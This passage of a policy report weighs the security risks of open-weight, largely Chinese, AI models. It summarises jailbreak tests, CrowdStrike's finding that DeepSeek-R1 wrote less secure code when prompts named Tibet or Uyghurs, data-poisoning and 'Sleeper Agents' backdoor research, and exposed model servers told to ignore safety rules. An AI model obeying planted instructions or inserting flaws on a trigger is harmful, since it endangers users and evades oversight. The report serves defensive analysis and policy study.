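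GLM-5.2 did better against public jailbreaks. CAISI gave it 30 malicious hacking requests and tried 30 known jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with few of the requests, and the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The two Chinese models were released within two months of each other and differ this much, so it would be a mistake to treat all open-weight models as equally safe. However, the test sets were different, and FAR.AI's researchers also used attacks they had written themselves.

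These results matter most to a company that offers a public chatbot built on an open-weight model, because its customers could use the same jailbreaks. They matter less for a criminal who runs a downloaded model and can remove its refusals altogether. FAR.AI's researchers stress that a developer cannot patch the weights people have already downloaded, though a host or a careful user can block a known jailbreak before it reaches the model. DeepSeek could do this too, because the researchers attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service.

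### Insecure code

A coding model can also do harm without an attacker. In November 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt changed the security of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan or a hospital. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, for 30,250 responses per model. A second language model rated each response from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled responses.

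R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, and 19% of the time without such a description. References to Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also significantly raised the rate. In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community but left its administration page open to anyone. A similar website for football fans had less severe flaws.

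CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, which is about 8 percentage points. Each description had only 250 responses, so the 27.2% rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and because it is the highest of 121 rates, it probably overstates the true effect. The pattern across several politically sensitive terms is better evidence than any single rate. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone, and suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general.

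The two Western models in the published comparison were also open-weight, so the study does not show that open-weight models write worse code than closed ones. R1 was released in January 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 models may behave differently.

### Poisoned data, hidden triggers and malicious files

The trigger CrowdStrike found was accidental, but an attacker could create one deliberately by planting documents on the web that a developer later collects as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a rare phrase with gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every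 size produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The experiment challenges the assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. However, it tested a nuisance attack, not theft or hidden flaws in code, and production models are many times larger than those tested. Closed models also learn from web text, so they share this risk with open-weight models.

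Behaviour that activates only on a trigger can be hard to remove. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

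Having the weights helps a little in detecting hidden triggers. Nobody can find a trigger by reading billions of unlabelled numbers, but a user can record a model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a simple statistical test on that activity could predict almost perfectly when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. Customers of a closed model can't run such a test. But the researchers had built the hidden behaviour themselves, and a trigger planted by a real attacker might be harder to detect. Users of most open-weight models also can't search the training data for planted documents, because the developers don't publish it.

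Loading a model file can itself be dangerous, because pickle, an older format for storing weights, can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The software company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. In April 2025 Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, said it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Those models were under 4% of the collections it had scanned, and many of the "suspicious" issues are harmless. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and cannot run code on loading. An organisation that accepts only safetensors files removes most of this risk, though such a file can still contain a poisoned model.

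### Exposed servers and flaws in the software around models

Ollama, the program that ran PromptLock's model, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it does not require a login. Anyone who finds such a server can use its models, copy them or add new ones.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different Ollama servers open to the internet over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could call outside tools, and at least 201 ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers could not classify the network for between 16% and 19% of the servers, which makes it hard to warn the owners.

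On 10 November 2026, a scan by the security company Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that 3,091 of them had labels that strangers appeared to have left in the list of models, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare internet address. Some owners may have loaded those models from their own machines. Rapid7's total is lower than SentinelLABS's, but this doesn't mean that owners closed their servers, because Rapid7 counted servers on one day and SentinelLABS counted them over nearly ten months.

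Attackers use servers like these. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that one group sent the decoy full instructions for an attack agent, which was to scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Attackers also targeted servers that pass requests to a company's paid closed models. An attacker who uses someone else's server pays nothing and has no account for a developer to close.

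Estimates of how many AI services are exposed depend on what the scanner counts. Censys found 267,915 internet addresses exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025 (Help Net Security, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, 2026). The count covers 44 products, and n8n, a program that automates office workflows, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses. Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which required a basic web login (Paganini, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, 2026). Mysterium sells privacy software and gains from alarming figures, but the other scans are also consistent with most services being unprotected.

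Two flaws from 2026 show how attackers can reach these systems:

- LiteLLM passes a company's requests to many models. A flaw in it let outsiders run commands on the server, and its makers fixed the flaw in April. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that attackers probably used it in a campaign that began broad scanning in May. Many of the victims ran LiteLLM or Ollama.
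- Nvidia's DCGM Exporter monitors graphics processors. Anyone who could reach it over the internet could crash it, and Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 in July. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers had found the tool exposed on more than 2,000 servers, though only hundreds were open to this flaw.

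The flaws in LiteLLM and Nvidia's tool are ordinary software flaws, and neither program contains a model. A company that uses only closed models may run LiteLLM, and a laboratory that trains closed models may run Nvidia's tool. Self-hosting does increase the number of such programs an organisation has to maintain.

### Separating the model, the host and the set-up

Public debate often treats "Chinese AI" as one risk. In practice, different people can fix different parts of it.

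| Problem | Where it arises | What an organisation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Political refusals, or weaker code after sensitive words | The weights | Choose another model, or retrain this one |
| Prompts stored where a foreign government can demand them | The host | Choose another host, or self-host |
| Strangers using the model server | The set-up | Close the port and require a login |
| Obeying planted instructions | The weights and the agent's design | Limit the agent's tools, and tighten its instructions |

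CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, so moving it to an American server would not remove that behaviour. This affects many users, since American companies already serve a large part of OpenRouter's traffic to Chinese-built models. Government bans on DeepSeek's own service address where data goes but do not change the weights.

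Many of the servers were exposed because of how they were configured, regardless of who built the models on them. In the scans of Nvidia's tool, 71 of the exposed machines belonged to the cloud company Voltage Park, which said its customers had set up all of them. Its security staff contacted those customers. The customers were not wholly to blame, because the researchers found the same unsafe behaviour in Nvidia's official version with its default settings.

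These parts are difficult to measure separately. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on its developer's service, which had a filter and had reasoning turned on, with the same model at another company, which had no filter and had reasoning turned off. Either change could explain a difference in safety. A test that changed only the filter would be more informative, particularly since reasoning seemed to make Kimi K2 harder to hijack in Gray Swan's contest.

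### How often users inspect and repair

Gilbert argues that people can fix the flaws they can see. Outsiders do inspect open-weight models. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning and saw it plan a complete answer about Falun Gong before refusing to give one. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, so anyone can use them to test or improve Qwen.

There is less evidence that security flaws get fixed. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V3.2 was public, yet it still worked on V4 Pro without changes. Users could retrain a model themselves, but Menlo Ventures found that few AI developers did this in 2026. Even fewer are likely to do it to fix a security flaw.

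The software around models is easier to repair, but users are slow to update it. Of the exposed n8n servers that report their version, 76.1% ran a release with at least one flaw rated 9 or higher out of 10, according to Help Net Security. In the same scans, 5% to 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, an older program that developers host themselves, upgraded each month, and the rate changed little when a new flaw became public. If that pace held, half of the outdated servers would still be outdated after 7 to 14 months. Users of Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded even more slowly until a ransomware gang claimed attacks on it. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had a newer version.

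Cleo's customers could install a fixed version. For a model that follows planted instructions, the nearest equivalent is a new release, which the user has to download, test and replace the old one with, and which may have the same weakness.

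## Governing models that no single company controls

The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every customer at once. With an open-weight model, the developer, the hosts and the users each hold part of that power, and some of it disappears when the model runs on a private machine.

### Who can act on each route

| Action | Developer's own service | Another company's hosting service | User's own machines |
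|---|---|---|---|
| Log use | Developer | Host | User |
| Refuse a request | Developer, through training and filters | Host, if it adds filters to the developer's training | Nobody, unless the user keeps the developer's training in place |
| Cut off a user | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Push a fix | Developer, for all customers of the service | Host, for its own customers | User, who must install it |

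A gateway keeps its own record of each request and can close an account, but the customer can then buy directly from a host. A cloud company that rents out machines can end a contract after a complaint, although it normally can't see what its customers ask a model to do.

Banning a user does much less to stop them from using an open-weight model. A customer banned by Anthropic needs a new account or a stolen key to keep using Claude, while a customer banned by DeepSeek can buy the same model from another company the same day. Bans by hosting companies have the same weakness, since most requests on OpenRouter go to models that several companies serve. A ban or a filter works across the market only if every host applies it. When someone runs a model on their own machine, the only remaining safeguards are the ones the developer trained into it, and anyone who has the published weights can remove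 them.

Hosts can act fastest when a model has a known weakness, because they can block a jailbreak on the day they learn of it. A developer can publish a corrected version, but each host must adopt it and each self-hosting user must download it, while the old version stays in circulation.

### Availability and market share

An attacker has to download a model only once to run it privately, so what they can do depends on which models developers have released, not on how many tokens other people buy. If every OpenRouter customer went back to closed models, the open-weight share there would fall from about 60% to zero, but GLM-5.3 would be as easy to download as before.

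Closed developers whose models refuse to help with an attack withhold only the abilities that the best open-weight model lacks. That gap is considerable for long, multi-stage attacks, judging by tests on cyber ranges, and much smaller for writing exploits.

Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, goes further, writing that the power to revoke access is a term in a developer's contract with its customers, not a feature of the model, and that the people whom advocates of closed models worry about "were never customers". This is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both caught attackers among their own customers. He is more convincing when he says that no single switch could turn off the roughly two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop.

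The attacks of 2026 also suggest that market share may matter for security. Where investigators identified the model used, it was usually a cheap one. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public accounts that a DeepSeek model powered the tool used against South Korean banks. Attackers can buy tokens for a few dollars, whereas running the largest open-weight models privately requires expensive servers. Popular models attract more hosts, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Popular models also run on more badly configured servers, which attackers can take over. Wide use therefore makes ordinary attacks cheaper, although the upper limit on what attackers can do depends on which models have been released.

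Over several years, lower usage could also lead companies to release fewer open-weight models, since they publish weights partly to win users. But the House committees found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A fall in demand might therefore not stop their releases for some time.

### What a rising share changes

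As customers move to open-weight models, closed developers can monitor less of the traffic for abuse. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data for August showing that 60% of token requests from America went to open-weight models, so closed developers could monitor at most 40% of those requests. Their share is larger worldwide, at about four fifths of all tokens in the middle estimate for June. The developers and hosts that serve open-weight models can also monitor their own traffic, but US authorities can't easily order a Chinese company to hand over its records.

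More organisations also come to depend on the models. The House committees questioned three US companies: Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support; the delivery company DoorDash, which has deployed several Chinese model families; and Anysphere, which built the coding model in its Cursor tool on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The committees compare the spread of these models with that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Replacing a model can take months, and the committees think AI will be harder to remove than Huawei's equipment because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

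Dependence on Chinese models is easy to exaggerate, however. Airbnb said its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Cursor's owners seem to think they can stop using Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the company told the committees that it plans to explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk.

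The cost of a restriction rises steeply with the open-weight share. Suppose a rule forced every customer of a gateway to move to closed models, and that they bought the same number of tokens at the average closed price. If open-weight models had a fraction *s* of the tokens and a fraction *p* of the spending, then

new bill / old bill = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*).

The rule would have raised the total bill on Vercel's gateway by about 35% in June, when open-weight models had 29% of tokens and just under 4% of spending. In September, when they had 71% of tokens and 23% of spending, the bill would have been about 2.7 times as large. Menlo's estimates for US companies, 19% and 4%, imply an increase of about a fifth. The real increases would probably be smaller, because customers would choose cheap closed models and drop some of the work. If the ban covered only Chinese models, customers could also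 use American and European open-weight models.

### How much time defenders have

Since nobody can recall a released model, defenders have to plan for attackers who already have it. The House committees reject the assumption that Chinese models stay safely six months behind American ones, at least in cybersecurity. Their main example is GLM-5.3, which took about five months to catch up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. The committees' recommendations spend more pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defences than on any other subject.

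The effect of the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a common program, the program's maker publishes a fix the same day, and users patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 40 days. If open-weight models can exploit the flaw 120 days later, three halvings have passed and one system in eight is still exposed. For a lag of *L* days and a halving time of *H* days,

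share of systems still exposed = 2^(−*L*/*H*).

The measured lag on hacking tasks is roughly four to seven months. The best patching data in the previous section come from scans of internet-facing Jenkins servers. Between 5% and 9% of those servers were upgraded each month. The table treats a month as 30 days.

| Patching speed | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
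|---|---|---|
| Half of remaining systems every 40 days | 12.5% | 3% |
| 9% of remaining systems each month | 69% | 52% |
| 5% of remaining systems each month | 81% | 70% |

At the Jenkins rates, the exposed share would take between 22 and 41 months to fall to one in eight. These rates are probably too pessimistic for a well-run company, because neglected machines pile up on the open internet and some owners protect a server without upgrading it. The table still shows that slow patching matters more than whether the lag is four months or seven.

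A longer lag would reduce exposure proportionally more among quick patchers than among slow ones. If a policy extended the lag of open-weight models from four months to five, the exposed share would fall from 12.5% to 7.4% among quick patchers. Among slow ones, it would fall from 69% to 62%, or from 81% to 77%.

The lag gives no protection against attacks that published models can already carry out. GLM-5.3 needed at most 48 hours for each of its Firefox attacks. Two days after a fix appears, about 97% of systems would still be unpatched at the 40-day rate. Firefox updates itself much faster than that, and not every fix can be turned into an exploit so quickly. But when open-weight models can already break a piece of software, defenders need to install fixes within days.

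The lag is also longer for some defenders than for others. Companies that received Mythos Preview in April could search their own code months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, while everyone else had to wait for their suppliers' fixes.

Official advice has concentrated on protecting American models from distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described how Chinese developers extract abilities from these models and recommended countermeasures. This advice may help AI companies slow the next open-weight models, but it doesn't help a hospital defend itself against the current ones. The FBI's November alert on ARTEX is closer to what such a defender needs.

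Companies that use open-weight models can limit the damage a bad one could do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that model files have not changed, accepts only safe file formats and uses overlapping safeguards. Krikorian advises developers to keep a second model ready for production so they can switch quickly if a supplier changes its terms.

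### The positions of the companies

In July 2026 some officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the industry objected. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But its signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask governments to give startups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

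Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips, hosting or tools for open models. Hugging Face's investigation gives some support to their point about defenders. Their claim that many people looking for weaknesses will find and repair them has less support, particularly on repair.

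Three days later NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA asks policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and also says that defenders need closed models. The founders' contributions include a framework for testing and tracing agents, a system for verifying agents' identities, and Microsoft's software for finding exploitable bugs. These tools can make an organisation's own AI safer, but they can't restrain a criminal with a private copy of an open model. NVIDIA also credits GLM-5.2 with helping Hugging Face contain the break-in, which goes further than Hugging Face's own account. In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which Virtualization Review (2026) describes as formalising a neutral role the foundation already had.

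Mozilla signed the letter even though it often disagrees with the other signatories. Krikorian thinks the important question is who controls the software around the model, because one developer can use a model to run scam calls while another uses the same model to run a nurses' advice line. He notes that the loudest safety warnings came as models became cheap, though he does not call that evidence of bad faith.

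Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". As Krikorian summarises the argument, nobody can monitor abuse or withdraw access once the weights are public. Amodei also wants rigorous tests before each release. Mozilla agrees with Anthropic that released weights cannot be recalled, but it concludes that controls on American companies will miss most of the problem, while Anthropic concludes that the decision to release deserves more care.

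### Tests before release

The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw the model later. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers submit new models for review before release. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the resulting framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, terms it does not clearly define. The review lasts 30 days, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release.

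The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the exemption covers Chinese models. The exemption is from review before release, and CAISI still tests Chinese models after their developers publish them, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Extending the voluntary scheme to Chinese laboratories would probably change little. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the talks said the scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that."

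The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. The life cycles do differ, but that is a reason to test open models earlier. A critic in Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that banning open models would be "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

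Closed developers have a different complaint. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by TechCentral.ie that a closed-only framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. But Fudan University analysts see a possible advantage for those companies, because passing an early test may help them win government contracts.

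Few outsiders can judge the tests, because the administration has classified the benchmark for cyber abilities and decided not to publish the framework. In a September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies in August they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

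A test for open-weight models would also need a different design. A downloaded model does not include the developer's filters, so testers would have to measure what it can do without safeguards. They would need to decide in advance which result should stop a release. Without that threshold, defenders would learn what to expect, but the test would not keep any model from attackers.

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from other developers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must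 evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

This applies the duty to the most capable models, where the case for it is strongest. But while a developer can reduce risks before release, it can do little about copies afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of how governments regulate open-weight models, concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

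### Duties on hosts

Companies that host open-weight models can see and stop requests, but no company can once people run the models on private machines. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, and should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that export controls can work only at particular chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

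According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for resulting breaches. Such a guarantee would be hard to give because many failures in deployed systems come from the customer's set-up, such as an agent with too much access or a server without a login, and a host cannot inspect every customer's software. A narrower duty for hosts to patch their own machines, block known jailbreaks, answer abuse reports and close attackers' accounts would cover only what they control.

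Such a duty would reach only part of the traffic, since US companies serve less than half of OpenRouter's tokens on Chinese-built models. Attackers could move to a foreign host or run the model themselves. Still, if many of them use cheap hosted models for convenience, forcing them to move would slow some down.

The duty would also burden honest users. According to an analysis for Just Security, export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse. Identity checks by hosts would be milder, because anyone could still download the weights, but they would burden small companies and researchers. Banks and law firms often want hosts to promise not to store their text, and compulsory logs would conflict with that promise. Compulsory filters could block investigators, as Hugging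 Face found with closed services.

### Protections built in during training

A developer could also try to make a model that stays safe after someone modifies it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society could reduce the risks. They point out that governments in Brussels, Beijing and Washington are all promoting open AI while leaving those risks largely unaddressed.

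The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

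Filtering training data would be harder for hacking, because text about how an attack works also explains how to prevent it, and a coding model trained without it might write worse software. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Developers would also have to be willing to use the method, and DeepSeek did not even close a known jailbreak in V4 Pro. Even if every developer adopted such protections next year, the models already in circulation would not change.

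### Procurement rules and limits on Chinese models

Governments have the most direct control over what they buy. In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. They also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

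According to the Manhattan Institute, Booz Allen found in June that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. There is no public evidence that a state has planted a hidden trigger in a Chinese model, but users can't rule one out, so an agency that handles secrets may reasonably refuse to use these models.

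Uren finds the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have problems that ordinary tests miss. He thinks dependence on cheap Chinese models is the larger danger. A model's country of origin is only a rough guide to its security. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. But in Gray Swan's comparison, Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier was easier to hijack than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A procurement rule could require each model to pass such tests in the configuration the agency will use, and ban particular suppliers where spying is the concern.

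Agencies would also have to find out which products use the models. Products such as Cursor's coding model carry a new name, so a contractor may not know which model they are built on. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times. Disclosure would help buyers, but officials seem to have intended it partly to embarrass companies, which would then have a reason to define "Chinese model" as narrowly as possible.

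Limits on private use would go further. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had taken no such action over the copying of American models. Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not effectively cut off US access, although Axios described it that way. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face could still download its GLM-5.2 and Vercel's customers bought access to it.

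Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke against a ban on Chinese models, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked the idea the next day. Both also had self-interested reasons to oppose a ban, since Nvidia sells the hardware that open models run on and OpenAI was under pressure over its own releases. But their practical argument is sound, because a ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models while attackers could still download them.

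Measures that slow the development of future models don't have this weakness. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 through proxies and shared subscriptions. They say that distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is the core of these companies' development strategy. If they are right, blocking it would lengthen the lag. According to Zhou, Anthropic has stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. The Commerce Department also issued an interim rule in November to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips remotely.

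The gain is uncertain. Chinese laboratories have strong researchers and many ways to reach American models. The signatories of the July letter warn against general restrictions on distillation, because developers everywhere use it to improve their own models. A longer lag would mainly help organisations that patch quickly.

### Public support for open models

China's government has backed open release as a policy. The House committees report that the State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they see this as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the same policy as open and "win-win", based on innovation and shared governance. Both accounts have a political purpose. The observable results are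 cheap, capable models with few licence restrictions. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

The committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

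US policy now aims to supply an alternative. The House committees recommend a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren calls the idea great and prefers it to throwing "sand in the gears" of Chinese developers. The strongest argument for the initiative is that it could limit dependence on Chinese models. According to a Just Security analysis, most governments, universities and startups will never build a frontier model and will adapt whichever open models they can get, so shutting down American ones would push them towards China's.

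The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is more modest. It directs the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models, according to Rep. Gabe Evans's office in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries" and publish comparisons of their cost, adoption and performance with those of American models. Evans's summary mentions neither money for training models nor a ban on foreign ones. Representatives introduced the bill on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting American openness while publicising the risks of other countries' models. The public comparisons could still be useful, provided the department tests American models as strictly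 as foreign ones.

The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection, rather than a subsidy, for leading laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk tests. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate on security. The institute admits that few models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' trade secrets. The number could be smaller still, because a model good enough to win customers from GLM-5.3 might also be good enough to interest people who attack those customers.

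American open models would give defenders a supplier they trust and could be harder to hijack. Attackers could still download the Chinese models, and would gain the American ones. Beijing's reported plan to limit foreign access would affect attackers more if it led Chinese companies to stop publishing their best weights. It would also cut off businesses that rely on new releases, and models already published would remain available.
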